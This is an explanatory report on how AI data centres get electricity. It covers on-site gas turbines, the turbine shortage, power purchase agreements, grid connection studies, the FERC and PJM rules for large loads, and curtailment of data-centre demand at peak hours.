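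Smaller turbines reduce the need for spares because each failure removes less power, but they cost more per kilowatt. The IEA assumes $2,500 per kW for a 50 MW turbine and $1,450 per kW for a 300 MW turbine. Spares don't help when a failure affects every turbine at once. If all the turbines depend on one pipeline, an interruption in supply shuts down the whole plant unless the operator stores liquid fuel on site.

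The spares are a large part of why on-site power is expensive. At the IEA's assumed gas price of about $4 per million British thermal units and an efficiency of 40%, fuel costs about $34 per MWh, so most of the $180–220 per MWh that the IEA gives for less reliable turbines must come from building and maintaining the plant. The owner may also have to buy all the turbines at the start, years before servers fill the halls. In Europe, where gas cost about three times as much in 2025, on-site power would cost $190–300 per MWh, so nearly all such projects are in the United States. On-site plants also need batteries, because turbines can't follow the sudden swings in an AI load.

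### The turbine shortage

Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but the buyer must wait for turbines instead. Worldwide turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, to their highest level in 25 years, according to the IEA. US buyers ordered about 54 GW and buyers elsewhere ordered nearly 60% of the total, which implies around 130 GW worldwide. The leading manufacturers can build only 50 to 60 GW a year. Waiting times have reached five years or more, and some buyers now order early for fear of missing out, which lengthens the queue.

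Data centres are only one cause of the US orders. The IEA could trace about 10% of the orders directly to them. Another 24 GW went to states with large or fast-growing data-centre demand, where utilities may have been ordering partly to supply data centres. Orders also rose in states with few data centres. Factories and the electrification of other sectors added to demand.

Turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously after years of weak sales. GE Vernova plans to raise annual production from 20 GW in mid-2026 to 24 GW by 2028, and Siemens Energy from 17 GW in 2024 to 30 GW between 2028 and 2030. Both plan to expand within their existing factories. Makers of small turbines have more ambitious plans. Caterpillar, for example, wants to raise its turbine production by 250% by 2030.

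Developers have announced far more on-site power plants than the industry can soon supply. The IEA counted over 100 GW of planned gas capacity at data centres worldwide, although it put the US pipeline at only 47 GW in a June 2026 presentation. The agency used satellite images to track 63 of these plants, with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, developers had not started work on 75% of that capacity, were clearing land for 10%, and had put up visible structures for 11%. About 5% was complete, the same share as a year earlier.

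The IEA expects just 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity by 2030. Because some turbines would be spares, this capacity would serve 9 to 20 GW of demand. In the United States, on-site gas would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data-centre capacity, so most new sites will still depend on the grid.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

The largest completed example of on-site power is xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Ostrovsky reports that the company brought a 140 MW data centre online there in 122 days. In 2024 and 2025 it installed more than 400 MW of gas turbines, according to the IEA, and removed some of them when a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of batteries became available. Developers call this use of turbines a "bridge to power". Once the grid connection is ready, they can keep the turbines as backup or remove them.

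The turbines that gave xAI power quickly reportedly lacked pollution controls. In a 2025 analysis for *TIME*, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed the turbines. The timing and location suggest the turbines were responsible, but Ostrovsky doesn't give the size of the increase or any measurement of its effect on health. The same machines would do less harm at a remote site, where fewer people would breathe the exhaust.

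### What a power purchase agreement adds to the grid

Under a power purchase agreement, a company promises to buy a plant's output at an agreed price, often for many years. The plant feeds its electricity into the nearest grid, and the company's data centre draws electricity from the grid where it is located. The contract doesn't route the plant's electricity to the data centre, and the two sites may be in different states.

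How a company's power contract affects the local grid depends on which plant it pays for. If a company builds a data center in Virginia and pays for a new solar farm in Texas, Virginia's grid gains a large customer but no new supply. A new plant in the same grid region adds supply, but a solar farm produces nothing on a winter night. A contract with an existing plant adds no supply unless the plant would otherwise have closed. In each case, the contract can still help the buyer by fixing a price and supporting a claim to use clean power.

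Data-centre companies signed agreements for more than 40 TWh a year of renewable electricity in 2025, about 40% of it in the United States. The IEA expects such contracts to equal half of the electricity used by commercial data centres by 2027. Gas or coal plants often supply the hours when the contracted wind and solar farms produce little, so the share of data centres' power that comes from renewables may be lower. Google and Microsoft have the stricter goal of matching their consumption with low-emission power in every hour by 2030.

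### Four companies' plans

**Microsoft** agreed in 2024 to buy about 835 MW from Three Mile Island Unit 1, a closed reactor in Pennsylvania, under a contract with the power company Constellation. Constellation aims to restart the reactor in 2027. If it runs 90% of the time, it will generate about 6.6 TWh a year, slightly less than the 1 GW campus uses. Because the reactor produces no electricity now, restarting it will add supply to the regional grid.

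**Amazon's** cloud division agreed in 2025 to buy up to 1,920 MW from Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant, which is also in Pennsylvania but was already running. The deal gives Amazon more than twice as much power as Microsoft's, without the risks of a restart, but it adds no generating capacity. As Amazon's data centres take more of the output, other customers in the region will need power from elsewhere.

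Google signed an agreement with Ormat Technologies in 2026 for up to 150 MW of new geothermal power, which uses underground heat and runs day and night. The plants would generate at most 1.3 TWh a year, less than a fifth of what the 1 GW campus needs. Google has also arranged special tariffs with the utilities NV Energy and Xcel Energy to bring new low-emission plants onto their grids.

**Meta** relies on the local utility, Entergy, to power its largest site, a 5 GW campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta raised the project's budget from $10 billion to $50 billion, according to Baeza Garcia's *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (2026). Entergy plans ten combined-cycle gas plants to serve the campus, which will draw about four times the peak demand of New Orleans, according to *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents*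 (2026) by IEEFA, a research institute critical of the plan.

Most of those plants are still proposals. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 Entergy was preparing to ask regulators to approve seven of them, and that one of the plants it was already building had gone over budget. *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (Arbaje, 2026) describes opponents' court challenge over the campus's undisclosed energy demand, the promised jobs and billions of dollars in possible costs for other customers.

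Entergy has also had difficulty buying an old plant. Its plan to pay $1.8 billion for Cottonwood, a gas plant in Texas, met so much resistance that one analyst called the deal "increasingly in doubt", Walton (2026) reported in July in *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant*. Entergy's chief executive conceded that Cottonwood "isn't the shiniest new plant out there".

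Meta has also signed nuclear agreements for more than 6 GW, covering both existing reactors and reactors that have yet to be built. The power company Vistra can sell it electricity from existing reactors, but Oklo still has to build up to 1.2 GW of capacity and TerraPower eight reactors. Agreements for small reactors are mostly conditional, so the buyer is committed only if the project meets certain terms. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* gives a total of 45 GW for such conditional agreements across all data-centre operators, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. Because these agreements are only options, the 45 GW should not be counted as assured future supply.

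### Will power limit the growth of AI?

In December 2025, Ho, Edelman, You and Denain of Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people think. Ostrovsky's economic case is based on the cost comparison above: companies that can afford the chips can also afford to pay extra for power. US electricity generation and demand have both barely grown for decades, so the long stagnation is weak evidence of how fast supply could grow if buyers offered more money. The growth of solar power in Texas and xAI's speed in Memphis support this argument.

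Others regard electricity as the tightest limit. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity constrains US computing capacity more than anything else. The IEA reports that bottlenecks in energy supply and chip-making have both tightened since 2025. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, turbines take about five, and a grid connection can take up to ten. Epoch AI's own data show that builders finish the largest data centres in under two years. The shortfall in PJM's capacity auction also supports this view. In Texas, large customers' connection requests grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, while gas plants waiting to connect totalled 57 GW.

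The Texas figures are the weakest of this evidence, because many of the requests are speculative. The waiting times are stronger evidence, because they show that buyers can't immediately get more equipment made, even if they can pay for an earlier place in the queue. If an AI company outbids a utility for a turbine, the company gets its power on time and the utility's customers wait longer or pay more. Epoch AI and grid operators can therefore both be right when the first says that AI companies will find power and the second say that the system as a whole is running short.

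Project size also matters. Meta's Louisiana campus is about 35 times as large as the 140 MW data centre that xAI opened quickly. Companies also can't all repeat xAI's approach while turbines are scarce.

Memory supply, as well as power, limits how fast AI computing can grow. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and analysts cited by the IEA estimate that manufacturers can supply enough memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, roughly the pace of growth in the IEA's main projection. Unlimited electricity would therefore not speed up the build-out much before 2028, though it would give operators more choice of where to put the servers. The IEA expects equipment shortages to ease after 2030 and says data centres' electricity use could then grow faster than it now projects.

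## Getting a grid connection and new transmission lines

Most new US data centres will still need a grid connection. Before a large site can connect, the utility and the grid operator have to check whether the surrounding lines and power plants can handle the extra load, and then build whatever is missing. This often takes longer than building the data centre.

### The steps for a 500 MW campus

A company that wants to connect a 500 MW campus in PJM's region applies to the local utility, which studies the connection and plans local upgrades under its own procedures. PJM studies the effect on the wider grid. PJM's tariff has no study rules specifically for large loads, according to the *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sent to PJM in June.

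| Step | Rough time | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Request and deposit | Weeks to months | Changes to the site, size or start date |
| Load study | About two years in PJM | Separate studies for loads, power plants and lines |
| Service and construction agreements | Months | Negotiations over payment guarantees |
| Substations and lines | Two to three years for transformers, up to ten for a whole connection | Equipment shortages, permits, opposition from landowners |
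| Energising | Weeks to months | Tests of meters, controls and protection systems |
| Ramp-up to full load | Three years or more | Unfinished halls, late servers |

The times for paperwork and testing are rough guides because they vary by utility. If the study took two years and the upgrades three, the campus would get its first power after five years.

Deposits pay for the study and are meant to discourage speculative requests. SPP, the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, charges a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit. It charges another $200,000 if the campus needs a detailed simulation of very fast electrical disturbances, and the local line owner can require $25,000 more. The total of $335,000 is trivial for a campus that would cost around $20 billion at Epoch AI's prices, so it is unlikely to stop a developer from applying in several places. Larger commitments seem to work better,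 judging by the fall in Exelon's list of likely projects.

Before energising the campus, the operator has to show that the site won't disturb the grid. SPP requires live data from the site, a remote switch to disconnect it, and a limit of 20 MW per minute on changes in load. At that rate, the campus would need 25 minutes to go from zero to 500 MW. An AI load can swing far faster, so the operator would need batteries or software to smooth it.

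Sudden disconnections are also a risk. PJM (2026) reported that nearly 4,000 MW of data centres in northern Virginia unexpectedly disconnected from the grid on 22 July 2026 and switched to backup generators. Voltage and frequency jumped, and operators had to rebalance the system quickly. PJM has since proposed rules specifying the disturbances during which data centres must stay connected.

### How a load study works

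Engineers start with a computer model of the grid at the hour of highest expected demand in a future year. They add the campus's 500 MW at its substation and check whether every line and transformer stays within its rating and voltages stay within limits. Then they repeat the check with each line, transformer and power plant removed, one at a time. The utility has to fix any overloads they find before it can offer firm service, which it would cut only in an emergency.

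The removals matter because a line can fail without warning, and its power moves to the remaining lines at once. As a simplified example, suppose a region imports power over three identical lines, each rated at 1,000 MW, and needs 1,700 MW of imports at the peak:

| Case | Load per line, all in service | Load per line, one out |
|---|---|---|
| Before the campus | 567 MW | 850 MW |
| With the 500 MW campus | 733 MW | 1,100 MW |
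| With the campus and a fourth line | 550 MW | 733 MW |

With the campus connected, each of the three lines normally runs at 73% of its rating, but if one fails, the other two are overloaded by 10%. So the region can add only 300 MW before it needs an upgrade. The utility could offer the campus 300 MW of firm service immediately and the other 200 MW only when the lines have spare capacity.

The three lines could be 100 miles from the campus. Electricity spreads over every available path between power plants and customers, with more flowing along paths of lower resistance. Nobody can assign a customer's power to a particular line. A large load can therefore overload equipment in another utility's territory, or another state, even when the lines next to its site are adequate. The engineers also test whether the grid stays stable after a disturbance and whether circuit breakers can handle the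 current from a fault.

Utilities can sometimes avoid building a new line by replacing the wires on existing towers with ones that carry more current, or by installing devices that shift power onto less heavily loaded lines. In the example, raising each line's rating by 10% would remove the overload.

### How regional plans absorb the forecasts

A study for one campus can miss the combined effect of many. PJM deals with this in its regional transmission plan, which starts from the same demand forecast as its capacity auctions, according to PJM's *Planning*. Planners model the grid several years ahead, including the forecast loads, then find overloads and choose projects to fix them.

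Utilities have to send PJM their large-load figures by early September, according to a presentation by PJM (2026). A customer who signs a contract in October 2026 would therefore normally miss the January 2027 forecast and first appear in the January 2028 forecast, 15 months after signing.

One result of this planning is the Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project, a 500-kilovolt line about 67 miles long that would bring more power towards northern Virginia's data centres. PJM approved it in December 2023, at an estimated cost of $424 million, and aimed to have it in service by June 2027. The developer, PSEG, still needed a permit from Maryland's utility regulator. Even on the original schedule, PJM would publish four new demand forecasts after approving the line and before it entered service, and any of them could change the case for building it.

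The United States completed 888 miles of new high-voltage line in 2024, about 13 times the length of this project. If many regions needed similar lines at once, construction would have to speed up considerably.

Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth in Dominion's area, driven mostly by data centres, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That averages $1.2 million per megawatt, or $600 million for 500 MW. Buckeye has an interest in a high number because its members help pay for these lines. The cost of connecting any one site can also be far from this average, because a campus that fits within existing capacity may need almost no new transmission, while the next one may need a whole new line. For the developer, $600 million is only 3% of the price of the $20 billion campus, but it matters more to other customers, who may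 have to pay part of it.

### Co-location and the dispute over who uses the grid

A developer can try to avoid the wait for a grid connection by wiring a data centre directly to a power plant, on the plant's side of its connection to the grid. With this arrangement, called co-location, the plant's output reaches the data centre without crossing the public transmission system.

A data centre supplied directly by a neighbouring power plant draws no power from the grid while the plant is running, which is the argument for charging it little or nothing for transmission. But it still relies on the grid to keep the frequency steady. If a reactor next to a 500 MW campus shuts down, the campus must either shut down too or get 500 MW from elsewhere. If the grid has to be able to supply that power, it needs the same lines as for any other 500 MW customer.

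FERC ruled on these arrangements in December 2025. It found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear rules for co-location and offered no service for customers willing to limit what they take from the grid. It ordered PJM to offer three new services alongside ordinary network service:

| Service | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Interim network service | Power when the grid has room, until upgrades are finished and ordinary firm service begins |
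| Firm contract demand | Firm service up to a chosen number of megawatts |
| Non-firm contract demand | Service up to a chosen number of megawatts, when the grid has room |

The campus beside the reactor could, for example, choose 200 MW of firm contract demand, and the utility would need to plan for only that amount. If the reactor failed, the campus would have to cut its computing or start its own generators to cover the other 300 MW.

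FERC largely upheld the order on rehearing in June 2026 and settled many of the details, which National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) sets out. PJM had wanted customers to reserve enough service to cover their entire demand. FERC instead let them choose any amount of non-firm service, including zero. They must install equipment that physically limits how much power they draw, because FERC doubted that fines alone would be enough. A customer who exceeds the limit pays twice the firm rate, and one who twice fails to follow PJM's instructions to cut load loses access to the new services. Customers also can't switch from firm to non-firm service for five years, since PJM will already have bought generating capacity for them.

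FERC took a middle position on the central dispute. Co-located customers pay for transmission based on how much they reserve. But they pay for frequency regulation, and for the plants that would restart the grid after a blackout, based on their full demand, even if the neighbouring plant supplies all of it. FERC declined to add a charge for customers who reserve no transmission but still depend on the grid to keep their equipment synchronised, because it found too little evidence to justify one.

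PJM used to let customers who generate power on their own premises subtract an unlimited amount of load from the total that determined their transmission charges. FERC accepted a limit of 50 MW at one location, with exceptions for existing contracts and for some factories whose demand stops when their generator does. Under ordinary network service, a 500 MW data centre with its own 500 MW gas plant could therefore subtract only 50 MW. FERC also decided on rehearing that such customers could use the three new services instead.

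These services may arrive too late for many current projects. PJM proposed starting them in June 2029 so that it could first change its capacity market and software. FERC urged it to find an earlier date.

### From a proposed national rule to six separate orders

The PJM case did not settle the rules for data centres that are not beside a power plant, or for those in other regions. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW to the transmission system. FERC asked for comments on whether customers who agree to cut their demand could have their connection requests studied within 60 days, and whether large loads should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need. Wright also proposed studying loads and power plants together, because a new plant near a new load can reduce the upgrades that either would need alone.

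The main legal difficulty was the division of authority between the federal government and the states. States have traditionally regulated factories and data centres as retail customers. Wright argued that connecting to the transmission system is part of transmission service and therefore a federal matter. PJM (2025) warned that a uniform process would bring its own costs and delays and could disrupt the existing process for connecting power plants.

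In June 2026 FERC chose not to write a national rule. It sent a separate "show cause" order to each of the six regional grid operators under its authority, which meant that each had to justify its existing tariff or propose changes. ERCOT in Texas is largely outside FERC's authority and did not receive one. The orders define a large load as one of at least 50 MW, well above Wright's threshold of 20 MW. FERC lists five issues for the operators to address:

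1. Efficient applications and studies, including alternatives to new lines.
2. Clear information about transmission costs, and protection against shifting them to other customers.
3. Rules for co-location and on-site generation.
4. New transmission services for loads that can reduce their demand.
5. A way to study power plants together with the large loads they will serve nearby.

FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said that separate orders would bring reforms faster than a rulemaking, though she did not rule out a later rulemaking. Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, add that orders addressed only to organisations FERC already regulates are easier to defend against challenges from states. But with separate orders, a developer comparing sites in several regions will still face different rules in each.

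### What the grid operators have answered

The operators' first replies, in July, showed why one rule might have fitted badly. The summary by Climate Solutions Law (2026) describes regions with very different supplies of power:

| Operator | Supply outlook in July 2026 | Response to large loads |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | Periods of insufficient supply | Joint study of loads and power plants, proposed in November |
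| MISO (central US) | Currently sufficient | Fast joint study, proposed in the autumn |
| SPP | 17.1% reserve margin in its eastern area | Temporary non-firm service, in effect since July |
| New York | Possible shortfall from 2033 | Reforms still under discussion in July |
| California | Surplus of over 2.5 GW | Large-load reforms planned for November |
| New England | Healthy reserves, little large-load growth | New study process from June 2027 |

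SPP was furthest ahead. Its temporary service lets a large load take power for up to seven years, whenever the grid has spare capacity, while the customer secures power supplies or waits for upgrades. In the three-line example, the campus could use this service for its remaining 200 MW. SPP also has a faster study for power plants that serve a large load no more than two substations away.

MISO proposed a 120-day joint study for loads above 200 MW and new power plants in the same zone, usually a single state (Howland, 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). States and clean-energy groups objected, saying the process lacked protection for other customers and favoured utilities that own both power plants and lines over independent generators (Howland, 2026, *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO’s large load-generation study plan*). The second objection is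 plausible even if the rules are formally the same for everyone, because such a utility can plan a plant and find a customer for it within one company.

PJM's first plan, proposed over the summer, was to cut power to new large loads before other customers if those loads had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). RTO Insider reported that FERC had also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, who wanted PJM to have the authority to reject large loads. PJM therefore has to plan for new customers even when it expects too few power plants to serve them.

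On 16 November PJM filed a new plan, Fast Energization. PJM would study loads, power plants and transmission upgrades in one process and cut the study time from two years to one. Customers would have to make financial commitments earlier, after a quick first screening from which they would learn roughly what to expect. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. The one-year process would still take much longer than the 60 to 90 days that FERC's orders set out for large-load studies, but it would also cover new power plants.

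New England's proposal, filed the same month, would charge a $50,000 fee and a $150,000 study deposit. Non-firm loads would have to cut some or all of their power use when prices exceed $250 per MWh, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). Patel's *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026) reports that five operators had submitted reforms by 19 November.

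Faster studies shorten only part of the wait. If PJM's plan works, the 500 MW campus in the example would get its first power after four years instead of five, because transformers and lines would still take three years. PJM acknowledges that study time is the part its planners can influence. Faster studies would help much more if a campus needed no major upgrades or accepted non-firm service until the upgrades were complete.

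## Cutting demand at peak hours in return for a faster connection

Planners size power plants and lines for the year's highest demand, which lasts only a few hours. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) found that average demand across 22 US grid areas was only 53% of the peak. A data centre that draws less in the busiest hours can run for the rest of the year on existing plants and lines. If the utility can rely on the reduction, it can connect the site sooner, because the slowest and most expensive upgrades are often the ones that serve those hours.

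A site that can respond faster has to cut its demand less often. In the earlier three-line example, if one line fails at the peak, the other two can carry only 300 MW of the campus's 500 MW load. A campus that responds slowly has to stay at 300 MW throughout the peak in case a line fails. If it can drop 200 MW within minutes, before the two remaining lines overheat, it can run at full power until a failure happens.

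### How the Duke study found room for 76 GW

Norris and colleagues, all at Duke University, estimated how much new load each area could take without total demand exceeding a level the area had already served. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for areas that cover 95% of US peak demand. The limit for summer was the highest summer demand in those nine years, and they set a winter limit in the same way. For every hour they calculated:

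cut = existing demand + new load − seasonal limit

Negative results count as zero. The curtailment rate is a year's total cuts divided by the energy the new load would use at full power all year. The researchers then adjusted the size of the new load until the average rate over the nine years reached a chosen value, such as 0.25%.

Suppose an area has a limit of 100 GW and gains a constant load of 10 GW. If other customers use 95 GW for 40 hours a year and less than 90 GW the rest of the time, the new load has to cut its demand by 5 GW during those 40 hours. That is 200 GWh, or 0.23% of the energy it would use in a year without cuts.

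| Curtailment rate | New load, 22 areas | New load, PJM | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 13.3 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 17.8 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 23.6 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

A rate of 0.25% is equivalent to about 22 hours a year without any power. The cuts are spread over 85 hours because most are partial, and in 73 of those hours the new load keeps at least half its power.

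In the study, "curtail" means drawing less electricity from the grid, so the 0.25% is not an estimate of lost computing. A data centre can draw less by computing less, delaying work, moving it elsewhere or switching to its own generators.

The researchers did not model transmission lines, so a campus could stay within its area's total and still overload the lines around it. They also left out limits on how fast power plants can start and change output. They applied the summer limit to spring and autumn, although less supply is available then because plants often close for maintenance. However, they also ignored the reserve margin above past peaks and assumed that data centres always want full power, both of which make the estimate of available room too low.

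The nine-year average may be the most misleading figure for an operator. A mild year might require almost no cuts, while a severe winter could require several times the average, with individual cuts lasting much longer than 1.7 hours.

Data centres that have connected since 2024 have also used some of the spare capacity. Even the 23.6 GW available at a 1% curtailment rate is less than the roughly 30 GW of data-centre growth that PJM's staff considered plausible by 2030. Norris and colleagues warn against concluding that the country can do without new peak capacity or a larger grid.

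### Ways to cut demand

The figures below are rough, because they depend on each site's equipment and software.

| Method | Response time | Duration | Computing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training | Seconds to minutes, to save the model's state | Hours or days | All of it during the pause |
| Move requests to other regions | Seconds to minutes | Hours, if other sites have spare servers | Little |
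| Slow the chips | Seconds or less | Hours | Often a smaller share than the power saved |
| Batteries | Less than a second | Usually a few hours | None |
| Backup generators | Seconds to a minute, with batteries covering the gap | Until fuel or permitted hours run out | None |

Slowing a chip slightly can save a lot of power. The power that a chip's circuits use to calculate is roughly proportional to speed multiplied by the square of the voltage, and a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. If speed and voltage both fall by 10%, this power falls by 27% (1 − 0.9³). The real saving is smaller, because a chip also uses some power regardless of its speed and its voltage cannot fall below a certain level.

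A server still draws power when its work is paused. The 10 kW server from the earlier example averages 8.4 kW in training and draws 2 kW when idle, so a pause saves 76%. It averages 3.6 kW in inference, so moving every request elsewhere saves 44%. If idle servers draw half their rated power, as some industry experts believe, the savings fall to 44% for training and 17% for inference. To save more, an operator has to switch servers off and accept a slower return to service.

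Training is easier to postpone than inference because no user is waiting for an answer. But the chips in a large training run exchange results constantly, so pausing a quarter of them usually stalls the rest, and the operator has to slow or pause the whole run instead. Inference requests can be moved to another region only if it has spare servers and isn't short of power in the same heatwave.

Norris and colleagues also suggest reducing cooling for short periods, citing an estimate that cooling uses 30–40% of a data centre's energy. This would save much less at an AI site, where cooling and electrical losses together account for about 13% of the power.

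Batteries and generators let a data centre draw less power from the grid without reducing its computing, but they require investment. A 500 MW campus would need 850 MWh of storage to run without grid power through a 1.7-hour curtailment event. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030. Many sites already have diesel generators for blackouts, but air-pollution rules can restrict how often they run.

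### Idle chips against an earlier start

A common objection is that AI chips cost too much to leave idle. For the campus with 1 GW of IT capacity, costs other than electricity are about $7.9 billion a year, or more than $1,000 for every MWh it uses. Its owner would have little reason to stop computing to save $60 per MWh. Cryptocurrency miners are far more willing to cut their demand, because electricity makes up much more of their costs. Norris and colleagues cite a miner in Texas that at times cut its load by 95% and in one month earned more from those cuts than from mining Bitcoin.

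The objection is much weaker when the reward is an earlier connection:

| Choice for the 1 GW campus | Cost of idle equipment |
|---|---|
| Give up 0.25% of computing | $20 million a year |
| Give up 1% | $79 million a year |
| Give up 5% | $395 million a year |
| Wait six months for power | $4 billion, once |

Even with cuts of 5%, the owner would take ten years to lose as much as it would by waiting six months for a connection. Generators would reduce the loss further. If diesel power costs $300 per MWh, replacing 0.25% of the site's maximum energy use would cost about $8 million a year.

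These calculations use the cost of the equipment and leave out the profit from its output, which could be higher than that cost. They also assume that flexibility shortens the wait. If the campus needs a new transformer with a three-year delivery time before it can take any power, offering to cut demand at peak hours won't get it connected sooner.

Data-centre owners also need to know how many hours a year they might have to cut demand. Some Californian utilities cap interruptions at 180 hours a year, about the number the Duke study gives for a 0.5% curtailment rate. The utility needs protection in case a data centre fails to cut demand when asked, since it gains little from doing so once it is connected. PJM already pays some customers to cut demand, and FERC (2026) records its complaint that they performed worse than expected in the year to May 2026, despite stricter tests.

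### Trials so far

EPRI runs DCFlex, a programme that tests flexible data centres. It had more than 60 members, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, and nine demonstrations as of February 2026. In a 2025 demonstration in Phoenix, software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data centre by 25% for three hours when demand on the local grid was high. The software slowed or paused jobs that could wait and protected urgent ones. The jobs stayed within their agreed performance limits.

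At 1.4 kW per chip, the test covered less than 0.4 MW, under a thousandth of the power of a 500 MW campus. The test is good evidence that the software works on a mixture of jobs, but weaker evidence about a campus devoted to one training run. A 25% cut is about the average needed in the Duke study at a rate of 0.25%, but the worst hours need larger cuts. New loads that could never cut by more than 25% would cut enough in only 50 of the 85 hours, and would need batteries or generators for the other 35.

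Google has more experience at commercial scale. Its data centres have postponed non-urgent computing when grids were under strain in Oregon, Nebraska, the US Southeast, Europe and Taiwan, according to Norris and colleagues. In August 2025 Google signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority that extended this to machine learning. The agreements show that utilities will sign such contracts, but the announcement gave no figures for megawatts or hours, so it is unclear from them how much new capacity utilities can avoid building.

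### When an AI load changes too fast

A load that can change quickly is useful only if the grid operator controls when it changes. The IEA has reported swings in load of more than half of rated capacity within a second. Training causes many of these swings because thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then wait while they exchange results, then start again.

For a 500 MW campus with a PUE of 1.145, a swing of half the server capacity is more than 200 MW. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, but large power plants take seconds or minutes to change their output. A sudden drop in load raises the grid's frequency and the local voltage, and a sudden rise lowers them. Swings that repeat at certain frequencies can also amplify natural oscillations between generators or strain turbine shafts. These risks are greater on a small or weak grid than near many large plants.

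Absorbing swings in load takes a lot of power but little energy. A battery that supplies 200 MW for one second delivers only 56 kWh. A slower ramp limit requires more energy. SPP's limit of 20 MW per minute would spread a 200 MW drop over ten minutes, and the battery would have to absorb about 17 MWh. That is still only about 2% of the 850 MWh needed for a 1.7-hour event, so a battery that smooths the load can't necessarily supply the site through a peak.

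Developers can steady a site's power demand with small energy stores inside the servers' power supplies and larger batteries at the site. Software can also raise and lower chip speeds gradually, or give waiting chips useless calculations. These calculations need no new equipment but waste electricity. If demand would otherwise be 200 MW lower a fifth of the time, filling the dips uses an average of 40 MW.

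Norris and colleagues note that a rapid drop in a large flexible load could disturb the voltage where the grid is weak. A utility therefore has to specify how fast each site reduces its demand at peak hours and how fast it restores that demand afterward.

### Texas's law and PJM's plan

In 2025, Texas made some cuts compulsory through Senate Bill 6, which covers customers of at least 75 MW. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that allows ERCOT to have them disconnected when it orders blackouts to protect the grid. The law also provides for a voluntary programme that pays large customers to reduce demand when an emergency is expected, with at least a day's notice.

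The compulsory cuts come only at the last stage of an emergency, so they protect other customers but do little to reduce the number of power plants Texas needs. The Duke study's 0.25% figure is based on cuts in every hour when demand would otherwise exceed the old peak, long before blackouts begin.

PJM's plan for new loads without matching generation would have cut them much earlier. PJM first called it "connect and manage" and later Interim Resource Adequacy Service. PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) sets out the design:

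1. Sites with a peak of at least 50 MW join a registry. Only load that starts after 1 June 2027 counts as new.
2. PJM compares the shortage in its capacity auction with the new load that has no matching capacity. The smaller of the two becomes the amount it can cut.
3. PJM divides that amount among utility areas. Utilities and states choose the customers.
4. When reserves run low, the utility has ten minutes to complete the cut. Sites may switch to backup generators where their permits allow it.

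If PJM were short 6,831 MW, as in the auction for 2028, and 10,000 MW of new load had no matching capacity, PJM could cut 68% of that load. If a 500 MW campus were an area's only new customer without matching capacity, the area would have to be ready to cut about 342 MW. If only 4,000 MW of new load lacked matching capacity, PJM could cut all of it.

A data centre could avoid the cuts by paying for new supply anywhere in PJM's region, such as a new plant, an expansion of an old one, or new agreements by other customers to cut demand. Delaying a plant's retirement would not count. The exemption would continue even if the new plant failed during an emergency, although the plant's owner would face PJM's usual penalties.

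Customers whose demand was cut would receive a credit, paid by others in their area who benefited. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) also describes excluding new loads that lack their own supply from the demand that PJM buys capacity for, starting with the 2029/2030 auction.

### Why FERC rejected most of it

PJM filed the plan on 13 August 2026, and FERC rejected most of it on 9 October, mainly because most data centres are retail customers, whose service the states regulate. FERC wrote in its order that PJM's rules would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (quoted in Gayed, 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*). PJM had tried to avoid this problem by letting utilities and states choose the individual customers, but its rules still determined which group they could choose from.

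FERC also found that the plan might be discriminatory, Howland reported. Federal law forbids undue differences in the treatment of similar customers. Under the plan's cut-off date, a data centre without new generation that opened in May 2027 would keep its normal service, while an identical one that opened in July could lose power first. PJM argued that new loads were causing the shortage and should not make service less reliable for everyone else. This is a reasonable argument about responsibility, but the older data centre strains the grid just as much at the peak.

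FERC kept the 50 MW definition of a large load and the registry, both of which took effect on 12 October. PJM can therefore collect data on each site's size, start date and backup generators, which should improve its forecasts even without the authority to curtail any site's demand. PJM may also file a revised plan.

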